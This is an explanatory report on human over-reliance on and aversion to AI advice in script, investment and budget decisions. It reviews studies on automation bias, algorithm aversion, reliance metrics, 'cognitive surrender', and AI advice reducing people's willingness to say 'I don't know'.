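# Treating AI as an oracle in creative and financial decisions

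## What it means to treat an AI as an oracle

A film producer has the budget for one of three scripts. She gives all three to a chatbot and asks which to fund. The chatbot picks the second, with four paragraphs of sensible reasons, and she funds it. She may well have read the scripts, but she never settled on a favourite of her own. Once she had the chatbot's answer, she didn't ask a colleague, go back to the third script, or consider how often chatbots are right about films.

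Treating an AI as an oracle means letting its answer end the inquiry. The term describes how a person uses an answer, regardless of what kind of system produced it, so it has little to do with "oracle AI", the AI-safety term for a system that only answers questions. One producer might treat a chatbot as an oracle while another uses the same chatbot to challenge her own thinking. A producer can also follow an AI's advice without treating it as an oracle, for example by ranking scripts herself before asking the AI, then changing her mind only for a reason she can check.

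The chatbot may also be right about the second script, even if nobody examined its answer. Skipping that examination is sometimes sensible. Most people treat the weather forecast as an oracle, and they have had thousands of chances to compare it with the actual weather. The producer has no similar experience with chatbots' judgments of scripts, and an investor who asks a chatbot which of three shares to buy usually has no such experience either.

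### Two errors from the cockpit

Psychologists were studying this behaviour long before chatbots. By the 1990s the aviation industry had filled airliner cockpits with automated aids, largely to reduce human error, and Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their collaborators studied whether the aids also caused errors. They called the problem automation bias. In *Automation Bias*, they traced it to the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", which means that people rely on the cue instead of looking for themselves. The term is now used outside aviation too. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, use it for the tendency to favour an automated decision aid while ignoring information that contradicts it.

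The bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong prompt from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that captured both. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed a waypoint or a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned this half that the aid could miss events or get them wrong, but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the session's 100 events, and for six others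 it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students who had only the instruments missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. The evidence against each instruction was on the same screen, and the students knew that this evidence was infallible.

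Over the whole session, though, the aided group responded correctly about 89 times in 100, compared with 84 for the group without help. This complicates any simple case against relying on machines, because an aid can raise a person's average and still lead to mistakes they would almost never have made alone.

The same researchers also tested professional pilots, who were no more careful than the students. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alert system falsely reported an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, even though the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. Working in pairs doesn't seem to help much either. In a second student experiment, Skitka found that two-person crews made as many errors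 of both kinds as people flying alone.

The producer could make both errors. She commits the first if she funds the second script even though her own notes say that the ending doesn't work. She commits the second error if the script adapts a novel whose film rights belong to someone else, and nobody checks because the chatbot didn't mention it. The second error is probably harder to catch, because she can at least read a wrong recommendation and disagree with it. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene before it ran aground.

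The students in the experiment could easily settle a question by checking instruments that were never wrong, but no instrument measures the true quality of a script.

### Aversion and appreciation

A second line of research found the opposite of automation bias, with people sometimes declining to follow machines. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to act as a business school admissions officer and predict how well real applicants had done after admission. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes from the same data. Some participants first went through 15 practice cases, where they saw their own forecasts, the model's, or both, depending on their group, followed by the correct answer. A control group had no practice cases. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for the next ten applicants.

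The model was the better choice in every condition of all five studies. Human forecasts had 15 to 29 percent more error than the model's in the admissions task, and nearly twice as much in a second task, about airline passenger numbers. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had just seen it outperform them. Seeing human forecasters make larger mistakes did not discourage people from choosing the humans in the same way. This tendency to lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person after the same mistake is called algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by the same three researchers, suggests a simple remedy, reporting that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly.

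As Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation*, participants in the 2015 paper's control conditions, who had not seen the model err, chose the model more often than themselves. The paper therefore doesn't show that people dislike algorithms in general, though later writers often cite it as proof that they do.

Logg, Minson and Moore's own experiments used the standard design of the field, which researchers call the judge-advisor system. A person answers a question, sees some advice, and answers again. The measure is the weight on advice, the share of the distance to the advice that the person travels:

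weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a producer expects a film to take in 10 million dollars, an adviser says 20 million, and she settles on 13 million. Her weight on the advice is 0.3, on a scale from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting the adviser's figure. People in such experiments typically move 30 to 35 percent of the way toward the advice, which is too little. When the adviser is another person picked at random, they would generally do best to average the two estimates.

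Logg and colleagues kept the advice constant and changed only its label. In one experiment, 215 people forecast where ten songs would rank on that week's *Billboard* Hot 100. They then saw a second forecast for each song, which was the average of 275 earlier participants' guesses, and could revise their own. Those who believed the second forecast came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 0.37, compared with 0.21 among those who believed it came from other people. The same gap appeared when people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph and when they predicted whether one stranger would find another attractive. A group of 119 researchers, mostly from the field of judgment and decision making, on average predicted the opposite result for the attraction experiment.

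The preference for the algorithm shrank when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. It also shrank among professional forecasters, who gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

Whether people over-weight or under-weight machines depends a good deal on the task. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* summarises a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies and 80,000 participants. People preferred AI where they thought it more capable than a human and where the task did not seem to call for a personal touch. They liked it for predicting a product's sales but resisted it for recommending films. People also readily turn to AI over human experts to forecast stock trends (MIT Sloan, 2025). Any general reluctance to use AI also appears to be fading. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela,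 2025) puts consumers' average aversion at about a fifth of a standard deviation across two decades of experiments, and close to zero in the most recent years. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) likewise finds a small and decreasing reluctance.

The producer got a single answer to a question that falls on both sides of this divide. When she asked which script to fund, she was asking both which would sell and which was worth making. The first is a forecast, the kind of task for which people welcome a machine, while the second is closer to recommending a film.

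This research is also hard to apply to the producer because the advice experiment makes everyone give a first answer, and she never formed one. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, explain that without an unaided answer nobody can tell a person who followed the AI from one who would have said the same thing anyway. Researchers build their formal measures of over-reliance on that comparison. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used some step-by-step procedure that starts with an unaided answer. Since the producer had no starting point from which to move, her weight on advice is undefined rather than 1.

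Most people in the experiments are therefore in a better position than hers, and this seems to matter. Kokje and colleagues asked participants to judge whether two photographs showed the same face. Participants followed the AI less often when they saw its answer only after committing to a different one than when they saw it from the start. If this holds for other kinds of decision, the usual experiment will tend to understate how much people follow an AI when nothing makes them decide first.

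### Trust and reliance

The experiments show that trust and reliance can diverge. Trust is, roughly, a belief about how good a source is, while reliance is acting on what it says. Explaining the results by saying that some people trust machines too much and others too little conflates the two. Lee and See draw a finer distinction, in which beliefs about a machine lead to an attitude, then an intention, then an act. In their scheme, trust is the attitude rather than the belief, and reliance is the act. Other factors can intervene at each step. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to switch it on. Another may doubt a system but use it anyway because checking is tiresome or nothing else is available.

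The students in Skitka's simulator show that people can follow an aid's false instructions without believing it is always right. Afterwards, they estimated that the aid had been about 82 percent reliable. The true figure was 94 percent, so they underestimated it, yet they had followed about two in three of its false instructions. Similarly, the pilots who shut down a healthy engine wrote on a questionnaire that an alert message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Among the people Dietvorst and colleagues tested, belief and behavior differed in the opposite direction. Those who had seen the model perform were about as confident in it as in the human forecaster, but most of them bet on the human.

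Asking the producer whether she trusts chatbots would therefore reveal little, because she might sincerely answer "not much" and still fund the second script the same afternoon.

### Scripts and shares

This report considers creative and financial choices together because they are alike in two ways. In both, the person commits money or reputation to something whose outcome nobody knows, and the result arrives months or years later and depends partly on luck and other people's decisions. In both, there are also plausible reasons on every side. A competent analyst can argue for buying a share or for selling it, and a competent script reader can praise a slow opening as patient or criticize it as dull. Unlike the aid in the flight simulator, which gave only instructions, a chatbot also gives a rationale, a written set of reasons that need not describe how it arrived at its recommendation. If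 the producer had asked for the case for the third script, she would have got that too, probably just as well written.

The two decisions differ in whether anyone can check the answer afterwards. Logg and colleagues contrast decisions of personal taste with domains such as investing, which have a concrete, external standard of accuracy. An investor who bought one of three shares can look up the price of all three a year later. One year's prices prove little, since a bad choice can make money, but a series of such choices gives a record for judging both the investor and the AI. The producer learns what the second film earned, but not what the other two would have earned, because nobody made them. And if she wanted the best film rather than the most profitable one, there may be no correct answer to compare with her choice.

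People may go on treating an AI as an oracle longest on questions where its mistakes are hardest to see. Participants in the algorithm aversion experiments turned away from the model because they saw it make repeated mistakes, with the right answer shown moments after each case. A producer who follows an AI's advice gets one result after perhaps two years, and if it is bad, the casting or the marketing could be to blame. She is in much the same position as the control group, which had never seen the model fail and mostly preferred it. This is an inference rather than a finding, since no one in the experiments had to wait two years for an answer.

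## How over-trust differs from model error

Separating the chatbot's mistakes from the producer's handling of them takes many decisions with known answers, which one film can't provide. It is therefore easier to begin with yes-or-no questions and return to creative choices later.

### Four outcomes

When a person makes a decision with an AI's recommendation, the recommendation is right or wrong, and the person follows or overrides it. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) bases its account of reliance on these four combinations. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) measured all four in an experiment on used cars. The researchers showed 240 people in Germany and Austria 16 listings each and asked whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. Participants also saw the verdict of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Three automotive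 experts had determined the correct answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right on exactly three in four.

| Share of all decisions | AI right (75%) | AI wrong (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows | 54.2% (good decision) | 15.3% (bad decision) |
| Person overrides | 20.8% (bad decision) | 9.7% (good decision) |

The column totals depend on the model, while the split within each column depends on what participants did with its advice. A worse model would have made the right-hand column larger. Model error here is 25 percent, and 15.3 percentage points of that led to wrong decisions because participants followed the wrong advice.

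On a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong answer always gives the right one, so the final score is simple arithmetic:

final accuracy = AI accuracy + correct overrides − wrong overrides

For the used cars, the AI was right 75 percent of the time. Participants corrected it in 9.7 percent of cases and overrode a right answer in 20.8 percent, which brought accuracy down to 63.9 percent. Overriding improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are correct, and fewer than a third of these were, so the participants would have done better to agree with everything. Schoeffer and colleagues show that as an AI improves, people can override fewer of its answers and still match its accuracy. If an AI is right 70 percent of the time, a person can override up to 60 percent of its answers and still have a chance of matching it. If it is right 90 percent of the time, the limit is 20 percent,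 because only ten answers in 100 are wrong and a person who overrides 20 has changed at least ten right ones.

Over-trust doesn't appear in the table because it is a belief, and people's beliefs about an AI only partly predict their behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations. Stated reliance accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in how often they followed them.

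### A hundred budget proposals

Suppose a manager must approve or reject 100 budget proposals, and someone later establishes which ones deserved approval. The manager and an AI each judge all of them separately. Both are right on 58, only the AI is right on 22, only the manager is right on 12, and neither is right on 8. The AI is therefore right on 80 and the manager on 70, and they disagree on 34.

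The numbers above are invented, but real ones look similar. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets containing more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. The AI was right 77 percent of the time and disagreed with the person in about a third of cases. Only the AI was right in 21 percent of all cases, and only the person was right in 13 percent.

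If the manager always follows the AI, she scores 80. If she could tell who was right in each of the 34 disagreements, she would score 92. She would still get the other eight proposals wrong, because she and the AI gave the same wrong answer on each.

Now suppose she has heard that people trust AI too much and decides to be more sceptical. Someone scoring 92 would follow the AI in 22 of the 34 disagreements. She also follows it in 22, but picks them at random because she doesn't know which ones the AI got right. On average, she adopts about 14.2 of the AI's 22 good answers and keeps about 4.2 of her own 12. With the 58 that both got right, she scores about 76.5, which is worse than if she had followed the AI every time.

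If she follows the AI in a random share *p* of the disagreements, her expected score is 70 + 10*p*, which is highest when she always follows it (*p* = 1). Doubting the AI at random would therefore lower her expected score. To benefit from doubting it, she would have to identify the proposals that were likely to be wrong.

### Two ways to lose points

The sceptical manager followed the AI as often as a perfect judge would have and still finished 15.5 points short. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to describe what went wrong. They treat the final decision as a choice between two recommendations, the AI's and the one the person reached unaided, and they define four quantities:

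- The **reliance level** is the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. Agreements don't count, because following the AI and following oneself then come to the same thing.
- The **rational baseline** is the best score available to someone who must pick either the AI or the person and stick with that choice throughout. Here it is 80.
- The **rational benchmark** is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who sees each case and both recommendations, judges correctly which is more likely to be right, and chooses accordingly. Here it is 92.
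- The **value of rational complementation** is the distance from baseline to benchmark, here 12 points. It is the most that having both recommendations can add.

The appropriate level of reliance is how often an ideal decision-maker would follow the AI, in this case 22 out of 34 times, or 65 percent. A person who follows the AI more often over-relies on it, and one who follows it less often under-relies.

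Guo and colleagues then imagine an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did but may choose where. She uses her quota on the cases where the AI has the biggest advantage. Her score separates the cost of following the AI too often or too rarely from the cost of following it in the wrong places:

reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at the person's reliance level) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

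discrimination loss = (best score at the person's reliance level − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

| What the manager does in the 34 disagreements | Reliance level | Score | Best score at that level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI in all 34 | 100% | 80 | 80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Follows it in a random 22 | 65% | 76.5 | 92 | 0 | 1.29 |
| Follows it in 28, where it is right on 20 and wrong on 8 | 82% | 82 | 86 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
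| Follows it in the 22 where it is right | 65% | 92 | 92 | 0 | 0 |

A loss of 1 equals 12 points. The manager who always defers has no discrimination loss, because she never has to choose which recommendations to override. The random sceptic has no reliance loss, but her total loss exceeds 1, so she did worse than the baseline. The manager in the third row makes both kinds of mistake but still beats the AI, because four of her six overrides are correct.

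The benchmark of 92 assumes that in every disagreement, something in the proposals, such as a missing cost or an implausible sales figure, reveals who is right. If nothing does, even an ideal decision-maker can do no better than follow the AI each time. The benchmark then drops to 80 and the appropriate reliance level rises to 100 percent. The manager who always defers now matches the benchmark, although she accepts the same 20 errors as before, and the random sceptic is now under-relying. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) likewise note in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that if nobody can detect an AI's errors, people should follow whichever party performs better on average.

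Most real decisions probably lie somewhere in between, though it is hard to say where. When every case is a different document, there is no record of how often the AI was right on that exact case before. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate the benchmark in two ways. For the generous estimate, they assume the ideal decision-maker knew the recorded answers, the same assumption that gives 92 in the budget example. For the cautious estimate, they group similar cases and work out which party tends to do better in each group.

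The scores could also be dollars instead of counts of correct answers, and a manager who wrongly approves one enormous project may lose more than one who wrongly approves ten small ones. But if the manager and the AI were both guessing, she could expect the same result whether she always followed it or never did. That is why Guo and colleagues measure the loss in score instead of the gap between two reliance levels.

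### When accepting an error is reasonable

Many researchers use a simpler rule, under which every accepted AI error is over-reliance and every rejected correct answer is under-reliance. Ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use it. Guo and colleagues object that the rule can produce contradictory diagnoses, and the random sceptic shows how. About 15.8 of her roughly 23.5 mistakes come from accepting a wrong answer from the AI, so by the simple rule her main problem is over-reliance. Yet she would have scored higher by following the AI every time, which suggests under-reliance. She relies on the AI exactly the right amount, but she doesn't know which answers to reject.

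The rule also means judging people by results they couldn't have foreseen. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two loan applications that are identical in every recorded respect. The AI predicts that both borrowers will repay, a loan officer accepts both predictions, and one borrower defaults. Under the simple rule, the officer's reliance was appropriate in one case and excessive in the other, though nothing distinguished them when she decided. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether the person had reason to expect the AI to do better than she would. If a person is right 60 percent of the time and an AI 99.999 percent, she should follow the AI when she is unsure, and her reliance is appropriate even in the rare case when the AI is wrong.

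Accepted errors have to be counted because they do the damage, and the four-outcome table includes that count. But the count doesn't explain why people accepted the errors, and different explanations call for different remedies.

Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues shows the difference. In the experiment, people answered multiple-choice questions from the law school admission test with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so Bansal's team suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI too often, but that correcting this alone would have helped very little. Nearly all of the loss was discrimination loss, which came from participants' difficulty in telling the AI's good answers from its bad ones. A general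 warning to trust the AI less would mainly have changed how often they followed it. The main analysis uses the generous estimate of the benchmark, which may exaggerate what people could have achieved, but the cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

Discrimination loss can occur because a person misjudges how likely the AI is to be right or how likely she is to be right herself, and the framework doesn't separate these causes. It also covers only choices between two given answers, so it doesn't fit a manager who can approve half the money.

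### Counting changes of mind

Schemmer and colleagues measure discrimination more directly, using the before-and-after answers of the judge-advisor system. They discard the cases where the person's first answer matched the AI's and calculate two proportions from the rest:

relative AI reliance = switches to correct AI advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

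On the budget proposals, the manager in the third row of the loss table switched to 20 of the AI's 22 good answers, so her relative AI reliance is 91 percent. She kept only 4 of her own 12 good answers, so her relative self-reliance is 33 percent.

Either number is easy to misread on its own. A manager who never changes her mind has perfect relative self-reliance, and one who always defers has perfect relative AI reliance, though neither distinguishes good advice from bad. Someone who switches at random is as likely to switch to bad advice as to good, so her two proportions add up to 100 percent. Only the amount above 100 percent is evidence that a person can tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones.

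Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Those who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation had a relative AI reliance of 29.6 percent and a relative self-reliance of 71.9 percent. The researchers took the second figure as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But these participants switched to wrong advice about 28 percent of the time and to correct advice about 30 percent of the time, so they mostly kept their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong. A second group also saw which words had influenced the AI. Their figures were 38.9 and 69.5 percent, which suggests they were slightly better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

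In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, the equivalent figures are 34 and 80 percent. The sum of 114 shows that people had some ability to tell good advice from bad, though not much. Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory, a standard method, to separate this ability from a general willingness to take advice.

That willingness can change on its own. In one version of the used-car experiment, participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. In another, they also saw its separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications. With the extra verdicts, people followed correct advice 74.7 percent of the time, compared with 69.8 percent without them, but they also followed wrong advice more often, 64.2 percent compared with 58.1. Their accuracy was about two percentage points higher, which could be due to chance. If the gain was real, it came from agreeing more often with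 an AI that was usually right, not from getting better at spotting its errors.

### A better model and worse decisions

A better model can lead to worse decisions, because how the person handles the model's errors matters as well as how many there are. Suppose the manager reads the 100 proposals carefully. She accepts the AI's answer on all 22 that only it got right and keeps her own on 6 of the 12 that only she got right. The AI alone scores 80, and her final score is 86.

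Her company then buys a new version that scores 85. She has heard how good it is, so she stops reading the proposals and approves whatever it recommends, which means she also scores 85. The model's errors have fallen from 20 to 15, but her bad decisions have risen from 14 to 15. Testing the two models on their own would have shown only an improvement.

The reversal happens only if the manager was catching errors before the upgrade and stopped afterwards. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Dunning and colleagues in which people were quick to over-rely on a high-performing system and under-relied on a less reliable one, so it is at least plausible that she would check less after an upgrade. The upgrade also has to be fairly small. If the new version scored 87, she could accept its answers unread and still beat her old result, and at 93 it would beat anything she could have achieved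 by choosing between her own answers and the old AI's.

### When the output contains no error

People can over-trust an AI even when it makes no mistake. They can also over-trust it on questions that have no right answer, although the discussion so far has assumed that every question has one.

Suppose a small theatre has one place left in its season, and its director asks an AI whether to stage a revival or a new play. The AI accurately forecasts that the revival will fill 90 percent of the seats and the new play 60 percent. It also correctly says that the revival costs less, and recommends it. The director books the revival without having decided whether the theatre exists to fill seats or to stage work that nobody else will. The forecast is relevant to that question but can't answer it, and the recommendation follows only if the goal is to fill seats. The output contains no factual error,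 but the director over-trusted it by believing that it settled the whole question.

Two investors may accept the same accurate forecast that a share will probably grow by 8 percent a year but could lose half its value in a bad year. If one retires next spring and the other in thirty years, a recommendation to buy could suit the second and ruin the first. The AI can take an investor's goals into account if she states them. Otherwise, any recommendation has to assume some goal, and she may not notice which.

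Fok and Weld draw on a distinction from the psychology of group decisions. An "intellective" task, such as a maths puzzle, has an answer that one person can demonstrate to the others. A "judgmental" task calls for an evaluative or aesthetic judgment and has no correct answer to demonstrate. The theatre's decision involves both. After the run, the director can check the ticket forecast and place it in the four-outcome table. He can't do that with the choice of what the theatre is for. No AI can build up a record of being right about that choice, so no evidence could justify believing that the AI has settled it.

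Some evidence suggests that people defer to AI on questions like these. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, cites earlier work in which AI advice influenced people's moral judgments even when the advice was inconsistent. People's reluctance to take a machine's advice on matters of taste probably helps only when they notice that the task is subjective. The theatre director asked what seemed to be a practical question and got an answer full of figures.

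Letting an AI choose can leave someone worse off even when there is no correct answer. Suppose a director asks an AI whether to stage a new play or a revival, and follows its advice to stage the revival. If he would have chosen the new play after ten minutes' thought about what he wanted, the revival is the worse choice by his own standards, even though it isn't worse by any outside standard. He loses nothing if he truly doesn't mind which play he stages, but then he could equally well toss a coin.

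### Would a perfect model end the problem?

If an AI never made mistakes, following it without question would be the right policy for questions with a correct answer. The right-hand column of the four-outcome table would be empty, so nobody could accept an error and overriding the AI could only do harm. Schoeffer and colleagues' equations would reduce to one, in which final accuracy equals the share of answers that the person follows. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the baseline and the benchmark would both be 100, and the appropriate reliance level would be 100 percent.

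Even if a model were perfect, the user would still have to know that it was. An AI that is right 95 percent of the time has about a one in 13 chance of getting 50 answers in a row correct, so 50 correct answers don't prove that an AI is perfect. A user who concludes from them that it is perfect has over-trusted it, even if she happens to be right. Her mistake does no harm with this model, but it could do a good deal of harm if she judges the next one the same way.

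Even a perfect forecaster would sometimes be wrong about films and shares, because the results depend partly on things that haven't happened yet. Fok and Weld make this point about predicting whether someone will reoffend, which no amount of information about the person fully determines. If the best possible forecaster gave each of a group of films a 70 percent chance of making a profit, about three in ten would lose money. A producer who relied on those forecasts would back some failures without over-relying on the AI.

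Even perfect forecasts would not settle questions of goals or taste. The theatre director could know exactly how many people would come to each play and still not know which one to stage. A model that predicts what he would choose after long reflection could work if he already has settled preferences, because his question would then be a forecast like any other. But people often work out what they care about by making such choices, and if he is one of them, there may be no settled preference yet to predict. He could easily mistake a perfect record on ticket sales for evidence that the model can also determine which play he should stage.

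## Why people stop checking an AI that is usually right

The manager in the budget example read every proposal carefully until her company bought a better model. She may have stopped because she was lazy, because she trusted the new model too much, or because it was a sensible use of her time. Psychologists have mostly studied how a ready-made answer affects a person's thinking, while researchers who study incentives have asked what the person gains by checking it.

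### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, where a person hands over part of a task but keeps reasoning about the whole, as an accountant does with a calculator.

They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. Each participant tried to solve seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Gizmodo gives a typical example: if five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but the right one is five, because each machine makes one widget in five minutes.

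In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot on each one. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation.

| First experiment | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of puzzles people got right | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
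| How often they consulted the chatbot | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| How often they followed it after consulting it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

The top row covers all the puzzles, including those where people never opened the chatbot. Since the chatbot was wrong about half the time, people who had access to it got about 51 percent right, slightly more than those working alone. As in Skitka's flight simulator, the aid raised the average score but also caused mistakes people would otherwise have avoided.

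People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 among those working alone. Those who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, which asked for a rating after every puzzle, people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

Participants who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, so stated trust predicted behaviour better in this study than it did among Skitka's students. Participants who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow the wrong answers.

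There are two reasons to be careful with the word "surrender". First, the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people are tempted to give anyway, and more than half of the unaided answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave didn't record people's answers before showing them the chatbot's, so some of those who "followed" it may have reached the same wrong answer on their own. Second, nobody told the participants that the chatbot was unreliable. Anyone who had used ChatGPT for short puzzles had some reason to expect correct answers, and by Fok and Weld's strategy-graded standard, relying on it could be reasonable even when it turned out to be wrong. Shaw and Nave also write that surrender isn't inherently irrational.

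But neither point accounts for the drop from 45.8 to 31.5 percent. The experimenters decided at random who got a chatbot and when it was wrong, so the wrong advice must have led some people to miss questions they would otherwise have got right. Those people could have checked the advice with a minute of arithmetic.

### 73 percent or 80 percent

Press reports of the study give different figures for how often people accepted wrong answers. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports 80 percent, while Kyle Orland's Ars Technica article, *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, reports 73.2 percent.

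Shaw and Nave measured how often people followed a chatbot's wrong answer to a puzzle after consulting it. In the first experiment, people did so 79.8 percent of the time. Across all three experiments, which included a group that had money and feedback to encourage care, the figure was 73.2 percent. In the pooled data, people rejected the wrong answer and found the right one 19.7 percent of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1 percent of the time.

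Both figures count only the times people consulted the chatbot. In the first experiment, they consulted it on only 52.8 percent of the puzzles where it would have been wrong, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42 percent of all such puzzles. The 42 percent is more relevant to an employer deciding whether to give staff a chatbot, and the 80 percent to someone who has already asked it a question.

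### Time pressure, money and feedback

In the second experiment, 228 people had 30 seconds per puzzle and another 257 had no time limit. On puzzles without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. People with the limit consulted the chatbot slightly less often than those without it, and followed its wrong answers about as often, 72.3 percent of the time compared with 74.6. But they were worse at replacing a wrong answer with the right one. In the pooled data, people under time pressure did this in only 6.2 percent of the cases where they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, about 12 percentage points less than people without time pressure.

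The time limit did less harm to people who used a chatbot that was right. Under time pressure, those who consulted it at least twice solved 71.3 percent of puzzles when its answer was correct and 12.1 percent when it was wrong. People with deadlines therefore have the most to gain from a good AI, but they also find it hard to notice a bad answer.

In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a 20-dollar lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group overrode the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.0 percent in the control group, and followed its right answers slightly more often, 92.2 percent compared with 87.6. The gap between how often people followed right and wrong advice was over 34 percentage points in this group and under 8 in the control group. They were better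 at telling right advice from wrong, whereas the extra verdicts in the used-car experiment had made people more likely to follow both.

Even with this improvement, people who got money and feedback were right only 45.5 percent of the time when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2 percent when they solved puzzles without the chatbot. Because the same people got both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show which helped. Feedback may have mattered a good deal, because it let people discover that this chatbot was often wrong.

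### The disappearance of "I don't know"

Someone who can't tell which answer is right can decline to give one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied how AI advice affects that choice in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

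The researchers used StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash to give the advice because it almost always got these questions wrong. In the first four experiments, people chose whether to see its answer. In the last, it appeared automatically. Some participants in the last three experiments gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer.

| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
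|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The Next Web reports that the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44 to 3 percent, the largest drop in the set. The smallest drop came in the second experiment, where people also rated their confidence, which the researchers suspect encouraged everyone to guess. Even there, "I don't know" almost vanished once the AI was available. With no money at stake, average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100, although only one answer in ten was right.

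Under the payment rule, a right answer gained as much as a wrong one lost, so people could expect to gain by answering only when they were more likely to be right than wrong. In the third experiment, people with money at stake and no AI got 27 percent of the six questions right and about 32 percent wrong, which would have cost them about 3 cents in total. Those with the AI got 16 percent right and about 76 percent wrong, which would have cost them about 36 cents.

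In the third experiment, money cut the average number of questions on which people consulted the AI from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would increase "I don't know" answers less when the AI was available, but none of the three experiments supported this. The AI had a large effect and money a small one, whether or not the two were combined.

The model was nearly always wrong, and people who had it answered more questions but got fewer right. It therefore can't only have filled gaps in their knowledge. Some people must have given up a correct answer, or never looked for one they could have found. With a model that was usually right, that harm would have been hard to see among the correct answers.

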